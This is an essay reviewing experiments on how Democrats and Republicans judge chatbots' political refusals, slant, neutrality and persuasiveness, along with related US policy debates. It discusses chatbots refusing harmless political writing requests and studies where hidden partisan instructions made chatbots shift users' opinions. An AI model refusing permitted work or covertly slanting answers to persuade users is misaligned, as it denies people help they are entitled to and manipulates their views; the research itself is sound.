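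The background can also look slanted. An account that dwells on citizens who lack identification would annoy the Republican, and one that dwells on fraud would annoy the Democrat. Even an account that gives both topics equal space could seem hostile to each of them, as the television coverage did to the students who watched it. Partial help therefore replaces complaints about being refused with complaints about which facts the chatbot chose.

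Stray and colleagues tested the answer that gives both sides on people who disagreed with each other, so the evidence for it is more directly political. If the Republican had asked whether voters should have to show photo identification, we could expect that user to approve of a balanced answer almost as much as an opponent would. Approval should be lower when the request is for a post. But unlike the other three answers, this one includes a paragraph in favour of photo identification, which the Republican can copy to get something close to what they asked for.

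### What party would add

Social media experiments would lead us to expect a large gap between Democrats and Republicans among these people and requests, and a small effect of whether a request fits a person's own politics, but refusals could change both.

Democrats and Republicans will probably differ little in how satisfied they are with refusals. Democrats tolerate the removal of other people's false or abusive posts, but that gives them little reason to like having their own harmless requests refused. If everyone's satisfaction with flat refusals is already near the bottom of the scale, Republicans can't be much less satisfied than Democrats, and people can't be much less satisfied when the refusal affects their own side. An experiment that measured only satisfaction could therefore miss both effects.

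People have more room to disagree when they judge the refusal itself. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study rated even a flat refusal near the middle of the scale for ethical appropriateness. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to call removing a false headline censorship, whichever side the headline favoured, and they may well say the same of a refusal. The party gap could still be the larger effect on questions about censorship, fairness or bias.

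The congeniality effect is harder to predict because people mostly ask for content they agree with. To measure it, researchers need some Republicans to be refused a Democratic post, but few would request one on their own. Telling them to imagine that they want it creates the same problem as the imaginary motives did. A Republican who is only pretending to oppose photo identification might be pleased when the chatbot refuses to help.

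Researchers could avoid the pretence by showing everyone a stranger's conversation, but they would then be measuring how onlookers react, like the people who saw the poem on Twitter, rather than how the user reacts. A better experiment might measure both by letting people make a request they chose themselves, refusing it, and then showing them a refusal of the matching request from the other side.

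Such a study might also need to be large, depending on the effect it was looking for. Suppose each person judges one refusal, equal numbers of each party see each side's content refused, and about half of all respondents call the refusal biased. Researchers would then need about 90 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30-point gap between the parties. They would need about 2,600 for the same chance of detecting an 11-point difference between the two parties' congeniality effects, the size found for removing headlines.

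## Whether people trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them

A chatbot that answers a political question can still annoy the user by disagreeing. If disagreeing makes users trust it less, a company whose chatbot refuses almost nothing could still lose the trust of one party. Soft moderation that reverses the message of a requested post is also a kind of disagreement. The experiments below mostly test chatbots' answers, though a few test other kinds of AI or labels on news stories, and none tests refusals.

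### Perceived and assigned agreement

Messer (2025), in *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?*, reports three experiments with 513 participants on politically slanted text and images made by AI. Participants who thought the slant matched their own politics accepted and relied on the AI more. They were also more willing to give it access to sensitive functions on their phones and to let it approve loans or moderate social media. Messer attributes this to people treating AI as a social actor and taking its agreement with them as a sign that it is objective. Support for moderation may therefore depend partly on whether people think the moderator shares their politics.

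But these results concern perceived agreement, so they are weak evidence that agreement causes trust. People who already trust a chatbot may assume that it thinks as they do. Or a general liking for AI could make people both trust a chatbot and see it as agreeing with them.

Suppose 50 AI enthusiasts and 50 sceptics read the same answer. The enthusiasts rate their trust at 5 out of 7 and the sceptics at 3, whether or not they think the answer agrees with them. If 30 enthusiasts and 15 sceptics think it does, average trust is 4.3 in that group and 3.7 among everyone else. Agreement appears to raise trust by 0.6 points, although it has no effect in this invented example. Assigning answers at random doesn't prevent this error if the researcher then compares people by whether they thought the answer agreed with them.

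Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding at random whether a participant gets a chatbot that agrees, which spreads enthusiasts and sceptics about evenly between the groups. *When AI is (not) in your camp* used this approach as part of five preregistered studies with 3,293 participants in the United States and Germany. Conservatives trusted conservative chatbots more, and liberals trusted liberal ones more. In two of the studies, the researchers directly varied how closely the chatbot's ideology matched the participant's, and a closer match raised both trust and the intention to use the chatbot. This is better evidence than Messer's that agreement itself matters.

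Experiments that assign people a chatbot that agrees or disagrees with them also have a weakness, because participants may not notice its politics. A liberal who mistakes a conservative chatbot for a moderate one hasn't experienced the intended disagreement, so the experiment will underestimate the effect on people who do notice.

### Agreement or a shared party?

A chatbot that agrees with a Republican will usually sound like a Republican, so people could be responding to its opinion or to the party they associate with it. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) separated these two influences in a September 2025 experiment with 1,983 American partisans.

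Each participant chose an issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 then discussed the issue with them for up to four exchanges. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a Democrat or a Republican and, separately, to agree or disagree with the participant. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs could be paired with a Republican chatbot that also opposed them.

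Participants were most satisfied when the chatbot shared both their party and their position. The table shows how much lower the other groups scored, in points on five-point scales:

| Chatbot | Satisfaction with the discussion | Willingness to discuss politics again |
|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −0.71 | −0.82 |

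Participants' satisfaction depended much more on whether the chatbot agreed with them than on its party label. Disagreement lowered satisfaction by 0.80 points when the chatbot spoke for the participant's own party and by 0.43 when it spoke for the other party. When the chatbot disagreed, participants were about equally dissatisfied with both parties' versions.

The pattern was reversed for willingness to talk again. Changing the party label lowered it by about 0.6 points, while disagreement lowered it by about 0.2. But the question was about future discussions with the group the chatbot represented, and partisans may prefer talking to their own side. So we can't tell from this result whether they would stop using a chatbot that disagreed with them.

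About a quarter of the participants failed a check on whether they had perceived the chatbot as intended. When Kim and colleagues excluded them, the main effects on feelings about the two parties grew somewhat larger, as we would expect if some people had missed the disagreement. But this result is less reliable than the one for all participants, because people who notice a chatbot's position may differ from people who don't.

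In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, a flat refusal from a chatbot lowered satisfaction by more than half of the rating scale's range, while disagreement in Kim and colleagues' study lowered it by about a fifth. The participants had different tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that most people would rather argue with a chatbot than be turned away by it. Kim and colleagues' participants had asked for a conversation and still got one when the chatbot disagreed. A user who had asked for a finished post would probably mind disagreement more.

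### Whether a neutral answer does as well

The experiment by Kim and colleagues had no neutral chatbot, so we can't tell whether agreement raises people's trust in a chatbot or disagreement lowers it. If the effect comes mainly from disagreement, a company can keep both parties' trust by keeping its chatbot neutral. If it comes from agreement, people will always trust a neutral chatbot less than a partisan competitor that agrees with them.

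A small experiment supports the first possibility. In *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), 66 American liberals and conservatives rated screenshots of answers to political questions, such as whether gun laws should be stricter. The researchers had instructed versions of ChatGPT to answer as a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the chatbot's performance 0.55 points more when its answer matched their presumed beliefs, and 0.56 points more when it was moderate, than when it challenged those beliefs. They trusted its morality 0.97 points more when the answer matched and 0.85 points more when it was moderate.

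Moderate answers therefore did about as well as answers that agreed with the participant. This fits Stray and colleagues' finding that people highly approved of balanced answers. Adding citations made no detectable difference, even when the answer challenged the participant's beliefs, so a company probably can't win over people who disagree with a chatbot just by having it cite sources.

In the first study of *Artificial Ideologies*, however, 483 participants talked with an AI assistant that was either presented as neutral or shared their views on politics, race or gender. They considered the assistant that shared their views more objective than the neutral one. They were also more willing to let it make decisions, and the difference in perceived objectivity statistically accounted for this. Conservatives responded especially strongly to agreement on politics and race.

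The experiments' results may differ because one presented the assistant as neutral and the other showed people moderate answers. Users can find their own views in a moderate answer, but they have to accept a claim of neutrality without evidence. The experiments also measured different things, trust in one and objectivity in the other.

If people judge a chatbot's objectivity by whether it agrees with them, a company that defends a refusal by calling its chatbot neutral may be least convincing to the people the refusal affects. A Republican who can't get a post in favour of photo identification, for example, has just learned that the chatbot won't help with a Republican argument.

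### Fact checks from the other side

Fact-checking is closer to moderation than ordinary conversation is, because it can mean telling people that a claim helping their side is wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested whether people resist such corrections from a chatbot that leans toward the other side.

Researchers built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT 5.1 with opposite political leanings. The left-leaning chatbot could search only left-leaning news sites and had hidden instructions to convey liberal principles. The right-leaning one was limited to right-leaning sites and had hidden instructions to convey conservative principles. Both also had to consult fact-checking services such as Snopes where possible.

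Nobody told participants outright that the chatbots had a political lean, but an introduction listed example sources, such as MSNBC and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and blue or red labels marked the citations. Most participants recognised the lean. However, their estimates of how far the chatbot was from their own politics overlapped a good deal, whether it was designed to share their leaning or oppose it.

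In the first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. Half of the headlines were true, and half favoured each party. Participants then questioned one chatbot about four of them and the other chatbot about the rest, and rated each headline again. In the second experiment, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight. These are the average changes in trust:

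| Headline and verdict | Assigned chatbots | Chosen chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, chatbot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, chatbot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbots' politics made little difference to these changes. When a chatbot called a false headline false, participants lowered their trust by similar amounts whether or not they thought it shared their politics. For true headlines, a chatbot designed to share the participant's leaning raised trust only very slightly more than one designed to oppose it. The difference was 0.11 on a scale where 0 means that two groups respond alike and 1 means that they don't overlap. It was 0.09 when He and colleagues used perceived agreement instead, so perceived agreement didn't exaggerate the effect in this experiment.

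Participants did show more resistance in one case, when a true headline and the chatbot confirming it were both far from their own politics. Their trust in the headline then rose less than it did when a chatbot they considered more moderate confirmed it. A Republican might hesitate to believe good news about Democrats from a chatbot that seems to be a Democrat. This is closer to distrusting the other side's boasts than to resenting a correction.

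It is less clear whether people resisted corrections of false headlines that favored their own side. He and colleagues write that in the second experiment, trust fell less for false headlines that suited the participant's politics. But under the paper's definitions, the sign of their estimate implies that trust fell less for false headlines that suited the other side. That could be because participants trusted those headlines less to begin with. In the first experiment, He and colleagues found no clear effect of this kind.

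Politics mattered much more when people chose a chatbot. Eighty-nine percent of liberals picked the left-leaning one, and 64 percent of conservatives the right-leaning one. Three quarters of moderates also picked the left-leaning one, so agreement wasn't the only reason for the choice. Some participants may have chosen the news outlets they knew or considered more reliable.

People can therefore prefer a chatbot from their own side and still believe one from the other side. Many even believed the chatbots' mistakes. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about a full point, as much as it rose when one correctly called a true headline true.

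If this carries over to refusals, a chatbot that declines to write a post because its central claim is false might persuade the user that the claim is false. The user could still resent not getting the post, even if the chatbot is right. Participants in these experiments, by contrast, had come to have headlines checked, could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked, and lost nothing when the verdict went against their side.

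### How people can distrust a chatbot and still be persuaded

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, found that Democrats and Republicans both moved towards a biased chatbot's position, even when it opposed their party's usual views. Opinions like these should be harder to change than beliefs about facts, since people might accept a fact check from almost anyone if it comes with evidence.

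Researchers randomly assigned 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them it might be biased. In one task, participants asked the chatbot about little-known political topics and gave their opinions before and after. One topic was covenant marriage, which is harder to end in divorce and which conservatives tend to support. On the conservative topics, Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger conservative shift, compared with those who talked with the neutral one. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot had about 2.2 times the odds of a larger liberal shift.

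In the other task, participants played a mayor and divided money among four public services. They showed the chatbot their plan, discussed it and then submitted a final version. These are the average changes when the chatbot opposed the participant's party, in percentage points of the budget:

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
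| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Every average moved in the chatbot's direction, although the change in Republicans' funding for veterans was small enough to be due to chance.

In each party, 54 percent of participants who had a biased chatbot said that it was likely or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot influenced these participants less than the others. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers didn't randomly assign who would notice the bias. People who notice bias may differ in other ways from people who don't, as may people who think a chatbot agrees with them. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest effect.

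It may seem odd that people would follow a chatbot they consider biased. But trust is a judgement of the chatbot, while persuasion is a change in the person's own view, and a small amount of trust can be enough. Suppose opinions run from 1 (liberal) to 7 (conservative), and a conversation moves a person part of the way towards the chatbot's position:

new opinion = old opinion + *w* × (chatbot's position − old opinion)

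Here *w* is the weight that the person gives the chatbot, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete acceptance). In an invented example, a Democrat starts at 3. A liberal chatbot at 2 with a weight of 0.5 moves the Democrat to 2.5, while a conservative chatbot at 7 with a weight of only 0.2 moves the Democrat to 3.8. The less trusted chatbot has the larger effect because its position is further from the Democrat's. The same reasoning explains why the conservative chatbot had no clear effect on Republicans' opinions of the conservative topics. They already largely agreed with it, so it had little room to move them.

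The way the chatbots argued may also have helped them persuade people. Fisher and colleagues found that the biased and neutral versions used similar persuasion techniques in the budget task, but the conservative version talked more about safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal version talked more about fairness. A Democrat can recognise that the emphasis on safety and sacrifice is conservative and still think that veterans deserve more money. People can also notice a slant without knowing the arguments that the chatbot left out.

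How much people already know probably affects the weight they give a chatbot. In the opinion task, which used obscure topics, four out of five participants began by asking what the topic was, so they had few opinions to defend. People were persuaded in that task, but Fisher and colleagues didn't report how satisfied they were. Kim and colleagues let participants choose issues that mattered to them, and found no meaningful change in their positions, even when the chatbot disagreed and annoyed them.

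The two parties might also differ in how easily a chatbot persuades them. In the second study of *Artificial Ideologies*, 636 participants talked with an AI that either shared their views or was neutral. The AI then argued against their likely position on a local zoning measure, which made liberals less likely to vote for the measure but had no effect on conservatives. This conflicts with Fisher and colleagues' finding that chatbots swayed both parties. A single zoning measure isn't enough to establish that conservatives are harder to persuade.

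These results make persuasion a poor test of whether people accept moderation. Suppose a Republican asks a chatbot for a post against a new welfare programme and it argues for the programme instead. The Republican could end up slightly more favourable to the programme and still be angry about not getting the post. A company would need to look at both changes in opinion and complaints to detect both effects.

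### Whether a machine gets credit for being neutral

People might accept more from a chatbot than from a person because they assume a machine has no politics. Huh and colleagues' experiments on news articles gave this idea some support, but people don't necessarily trust a machine more when it seems less biased.

*Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people judged political news stories by human journalists or news-writing programs. They considered the programs less biased but trusted the journalists more and viewed them more positively. The experiment also varied how far the news outlet's ideology was from the reader's, and readers found stories less credible as that distance increased.

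Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) compared AI directly with partisan news outlets in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* They showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of social media posts with news headlines, and asked which headline in each pair they trusted more and which they would rather read. This was a conjoint experiment, meaning that the posts' features varied at random so that the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

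The source was Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or an invented outlet called "AI News", which supposedly published stories without human involvement. The post could also name a human author, say that AI had written the article or give no author. Zoizner and colleagues expected people to rank AI below the partisan outlet on their own side but above the one on the other side.

People preferred their own side's outlet, but they rated AI news as negatively as news from the other side. Republicans typically rated it no better than news from MSNBC, and Democrats typically rated it no better than news from Fox News. The result was much the same for divisive and less divisive issues, and it didn't depend on what people thought of AI in general or how much they trusted the media.

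Readers may have avoided "AI News" partly because they had never heard of it. Fox News and MSNBC have had decades to build a reputation, and readers might also have avoided an unknown outlet run by humans. People may also want a journalist to investigate a story and take responsibility for it, but they don't expect that of a chatbot that explains a tax law.

Both experiments concern labels on news, so their results don't measure how much people trust ChatGPT. They show that people can consider a source unbiased and still not trust it. A chatbot's reputation for neutrality could therefore protect it from accusations of partisanship without making users more willing to accept its decisions.

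Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, tested AI in a role closer to a moderator's. Participants read randomly assigned short stories in which an AI system analysed decisions by judges or bank managers and flagged possible prejudice. The system was a program for finding statistical patterns, not a chatbot. In one story, it found that a manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, it found that a judge had ruled unusually often against companies in pollution cases. The first verdict would appeal more to liberals and the second more to conservatives.

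In the first two experiments, which had 201 and 301 participants, people were more willing to have the judge or manager investigated when the AI's verdict fitted their politics. This suggests they didn't see the AI as fully neutral. Their politics had a clear effect on how much they said they trusted the AI only in the second experiment.

Liu and Moore expected conservatives to be more influenced than liberals by whether a verdict suited them, but found the opposite. Only about a fifth of the participants leaned right, so the experiments provide better evidence of how strongly liberals react than of how strongly conservatives do.

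## What makes partisans see a chatbot as biased

Someone who calls a chatbot biased may have noticed a slant in its answers, or may only have heard that the company behind it favours the other party. These two causes are hard to separate in everyday use, because people who have heard that ChatGPT is left-wing read its answers with that in mind. Two American experiments separated them. In one, people judged answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. In the other, everyone talked with the same chatbot, but the researchers warned only some people that it was biased against their party. Neither experiment included a refusal to answer.

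### Judging answers without knowing who wrote them

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University released the first experiment in May 2025. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies, as Harrison (2025) describes in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Then 10,007 Americans each compared about 18 pairs of anonymous answers and judged their slant.

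Hall explains the scoring in *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay from late 2025. Respondents said whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, and the researchers averaged their judgements. As an invented example, suppose "left" counts as −1, "not slanted" as 0 and "right" as +1. If 45 of 100 people call an answer left-leaning, 40 see no slant and 15 call it right-leaning, the answer scores −0.30. A model's overall slant is its average score across the questions.

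A question like whether to keep the death penalty has no correct answer from which to measure bias, so the researchers used comparisons, which could only show how slanted an answer looked relative to others. One of Alibaba's models wrote that the country should abolish the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, and respondents saw this as left-leaning. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, but a reader might not notice that until they saw another answer that did. Respondents also saw slant in the other direction, rating an answer from Amazon's Nova model as fairly right-leaning.

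For 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, but Republicans saw a stronger one. OpenAI's models looked the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's, which looked the least. Models from Elon Musk's xAI looked the second most slanted, although Musk promotes its chatbot, Grok, as an alternative to "woke" AI.

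### Is perceived bias only a partisan reflex?

If the hostile media effect were the only influence on how people judge chatbots, Republicans would call the answers left-wing and Democrats would call them right-wing. These invented scores show how the results would look under three explanations, with negative numbers for a left slant:

| | Republicans' rating | Democrats' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reader's party matters | −0.3 | +0.3 |
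| Only the answer matters | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Both matter | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The actual results resemble the third row. Democrats also saw a left slant, though a smaller one, and a Democrat who calls an answer left-leaning isn't defending the party. Partisan reflex therefore can't be the whole reason Republicans consider chatbots biased.

It's harder to say how much it contributes. In the third row, Republicans could be exaggerating a slant of −0.1 that Democrats judge accurately, or Democrats could be overlooking most of a slant of −0.5 that Republicans judge accurately. Either would produce the same ratings.

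An average score can also hide partisans' tendency to see an answer as favoring the other side. If every Republican called an answer left-wing and an equal number of Democrats called it right-wing, it would score zero and look neutral. A company that wants to know how partisans see its chatbot should therefore check each party's ratings separately.

Some companies' models looked much more slanted than others to respondents, who didn't know which company had produced which answer. Democrats might have seen a left slant only because they had heard that AI leans left, but that wouldn't explain the differences between companies.

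An answer could also look slanted because the facts favour one side. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their results, because most of their questions involve trade-offs between values that facts can't settle. Hall acknowledged to Harrison that an answer may seem neutral to users without being factually correct, and vice versa. So the ratings are good evidence of what Americans perceive, but a company can't use them to determine what its chatbot ought to say.

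### Newer models

Hall's essay gives more recent ratings, from the late summer of 2025. Respondents saw a noticeable left slant in every major model except Google's Gemini, and they now saw the strongest slant in Grok. Republicans again saw a stronger left slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left slant in three of the five models.

Nobody appears to have published comparable ratings of models released in 2026. The closest substitute is a Washington Post test that reused the researchers' questions, described in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). A Post reporter, rather than a sample of the public, decided whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gemini presented both sides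 in more than 90 percent of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57 percent of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the rest, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

However, the Post limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. The critic who wrote *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test and then removed its restrictions one at a time. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments. The first row is the Post's own result, and the others come from the critic:

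| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | 80% | 43% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources. Few Republicans support this, so a model that gives only arguments against it isn't favouring Democrats. The critic kept only questions where at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

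The same objection applies in part to the public ratings. Schaul notes that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall gave models the same instructions, except that they allowed longer answers. One instruction was not to give "the essay" a title, and the critic suspects that the word "essay" encouraged models to argue for one side. In normal use, people may therefore see less slant than the respondents did.

But an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. When the critic had AI models rescore the answers by a stricter standard, 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, though only 21 percent failed to seriously consider right-leaning arguments. For Claude, the figures were 29 percent and zero. A Republican could therefore fairly complain about a GPT-5.5 answer that the simpler test would count as balanced. These scores can't replace public ratings, because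 Hall's team found that AI models' judgements of slant often differ from people's.

One of the causes the critic suggests could also affect refusals. Companies train their models hardest to avoid bigotry, and bigoted text on the internet often appears alongside support for Trump and links to conservative websites. A model might therefore learn to avoid some ordinary conservative positions too. This is still a hypothesis, but it could explain why ChatGPT refused to draw right-wing images about race and gender in 2024.

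### Telling a chatbot to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested whether a short instruction to be neutral would make models look less biased. The answers became more ambivalent, with more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". Google's answer on the death penalty, for example, expressed uncertainty and gave strong arguments for both positions.

Respondents saw less slant in the new answers and considered them better. According to the Polarization Research Lab, which Westwood directs, the instruction reduced the perceived left slant particularly among Republicans. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. The small size of this increase isn't surprising, since people who want help with nonpolitical tasks, such as writing a cover letter, have little reason to care about a chatbot's political slant.

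Hall's later ratings offer some further support. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they considered unslanted highest for quality, above even answers slanted towards their own side. This evidence is weaker, since people may call an answer unslanted just because they like it. The test of the instruction avoids that problem by changing the answers themselves.

The same instruction probably would not make refusals look less biased. Hall told the Post that people like it when a model "puts in the effort to describe all of the different arguments". A refusal shows no such effort and contains few or no arguments that a reader could find balanced.

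People also judge refusals differently from answers. A reader can spot a slant in an answer about the death penalty by noticing which arguments it includes. But "I can't help with that" is the same whether the user asked for a poem about Trump or Biden, so a user can see bias only in the reason given or by learning that the chatbot granted someone else's request. More neutral wording could remove an insulting reason, but it wouldn't help if the chatbot refused one party more often.

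Instructing a chatbot to be neutral could even create new complaints about writing tasks, because users who ask for a speech don't want arguments for both sides instead. Republicans and Democrats might then be annoyed with the chatbot even if they agree that it is unbiased.

Too much neutrality can look absurd as well. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's tweeting of memes had done more harm to society, and it replied that this was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed the answer. Hall thinks models should present the competing views when a question depends on values, but state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. Partisans will often disagree about which kind of question they have asked, so this rule can't end disputes over bias.

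### When a chatbot's reputation and answers differ

Musk has promoted Grok as anti-"woke", but respondents who didn't know they were reading Grok's answers placed it furthest to the left. In the Post's test, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Gab, a right-wing social media site, says it built its model Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles", yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

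A Republican who knew only the marketing might therefore expect either chatbot to be friendly to their side, while a Democrat might expect both to be unfriendly to theirs. To find out how much such expectations matter, researchers need to vary what people hear about a chatbot while keeping the chatbot the same.

### Warning people that ChatGPT opposes their party

DiGiuseppe and Robison ran their study between December 17, 2025 and January 4, 2026. Their 2,144 participants first read pairs of statements about the economy and chose one from each pair. One statement reflected the usual view of academic economists, and the other was what the researchers call a misconception. The six misconceptions included the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing.

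Each participant then discussed a misconception they held with GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, for three rounds. The model had instructions to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence. Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups:

| Group | What participants read first | Average fall in agreement with the misconception |
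|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about bias | 1.20 |
| General warning | AI systems can be biased despite companies' efforts | about 1.2 |
| Light partisan warning | ChatGPT's training data leans towards the other party | 0.93 |
| Strong partisan warning | The same, with details linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party | 0.86 |

The conversation changed people's minds considerably in every group, as measured on a 0-to-4 agreement scale. But the strong warning made the conversation 28 percent less persuasive than in the control group (95 percent confidence interval: 16 to 40 percent), and the light warning made it 23 percent less persuasive. In the control group, 34 percent of people gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22 percent after the strong warning.

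The general warning that AI has biases had no detectable effect. People apparently didn't mind hearing it as long as nobody told them the bias was against their party. A company can therefore probably admit that its chatbot is imperfect without losing much influence. The details about Altman added little, since the two partisan warnings had similar effects.

The details shown to each party were true. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Biden, and they saw a photograph of Altman with the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised the Democratic Party, and they saw a photograph of Altman with Trump. A campaigner could make the same company look hostile to either party just by choosing which facts to mention.

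### Did the warning affect both parties?

In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Both partisan warnings made members of each party more likely to say so, and the difference between the parties was then too small to distinguish from chance. Greater suspicion is therefore not a fixed trait of Republicans, since Democrats can become about as suspicious after reading a few paragraphs.

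The warnings also made the chatbot less persuasive to members of both parties. The drop looked larger among Democrats, but a difference at least that large would occur about 40 percent of the time even if the parties reacted alike. A somewhat larger drop among Democrats would make sense, because many Republicans had already heard politicians and news outlets complain about "woke AI" and so had less to learn from the warning.

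DiGiuseppe and Robison found no clear sign that the warning's effect depended on how strongly people identified with their party, how much they distrusted the other party, how much they trusted AI beforehand or whether the misconception fitted their party. If people had mainly been defending their party's positions, a warning should have mattered more to a Republican who believed that tax cuts pay for themselves than to a Democrat who believed it. The participants seem to have been reacting to the chatbot as a source, although these comparisons involve smaller groups and could miss modest differences.

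This conflicts with Fisher and colleagues' finding that people who noticed a chatbot's bias were persuaded about as much as people who didn't. DiGiuseppe and Robison's evidence is stronger, because they randomly chose who was told about the bias. But even the strong warning left most of the persuasion intact.

### How people argued with the chatbot

People who suspect a chatbot of bias could stop paying attention to it, or they could argue back. To find out which they did, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another AI model read the conversations two at a time and decide which person was more argumentative. It compared each conversation with about 30 others, and the researchers turned the results into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a method also used to rank chess players:

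probability that A looks more argumentative than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two people's scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent, and if *a* is one point higher, it's about 73 percent. The researchers chose the scores that best fit all the comparisons. They measured dismissiveness the same way and used the number of words people wrote as a sign of effort.

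People who read the strong warning wrote and argued more than the control group, and there was little evidence that they became more dismissive or lost interest. This suggests that the warning made people defend their opinions. A company therefore couldn't detect suspicion by looking for shorter conversations, because suspicious users may write longer messages.

The same users might react differently to a refusal, since it gives them no argument to answer. They could dispute the refusal, rephrase the request or leave. A person who had just read a warning that ChatGPT opposed their party would also already have an explanation for the refusal. No experiment has combined such a warning with a refusal, so we don't know whether the warning would make people angrier or just confirm what they expected.

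The strong warning lowered ratings of how persuasive ChatGPT had been by 0.31 standard deviations, about three times as much as it lowered general trust in chatbots. This may be partly because the trust question asked about AI chatbots in general, while the warning was specifically about ChatGPT. The strong warning also reduced support for politicians using AI to learn about policy, by 0.24 standard deviations.

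These effects followed a single short conversation that began right after the warning. At the end of the survey, between 76 and 80 percent of participants could correctly say whether they had read about a bias and, if so, which one. Outside an experiment, people may hear an accusation of bias weeks before they use a chatbot and forget it by then. But they may also hear it hundreds of times, which a short experiment can't reproduce.

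### Where the warnings come from

Many of the warnings that Republicans hear come from the government. Trump has often called AI "woke", and in July 2025 he signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Schaul, the order required AI models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". It applies to the AI that the government uses. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a December 2025 Reuters report that the government would require companies to measure political bias in the AI they sell to it. The order doesn't set rules for what ordinary ChatGPT users see, but those users still hear the accusation that AI is "woke".

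In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive businesses, proposed going further. Under its draft policy, a company could be deceiving its customers if it distorts a chatbot's output to serve "undisclosed ideological objectives" (FTC, 2026). Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that this could cover training chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against certain groups. In the proposal, the FTC also criticises a Colorado law on AI discrimination, which it says forces companies to change what their models produce.

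The word "undisclosed" could matter for moderation. A company that publishes its rules, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, might argue that a chatbot following them deceives nobody. Soft moderation that the user doesn't notice and the company hasn't described would be harder to defend.

Both FTC commissioners voted to publish the draft, and the public had until July 31 to comment. Tori Noble and Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the agency to withdraw it. They argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. At the end of August, the official record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. The agency doesn't appear to have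 adopted a final version since.

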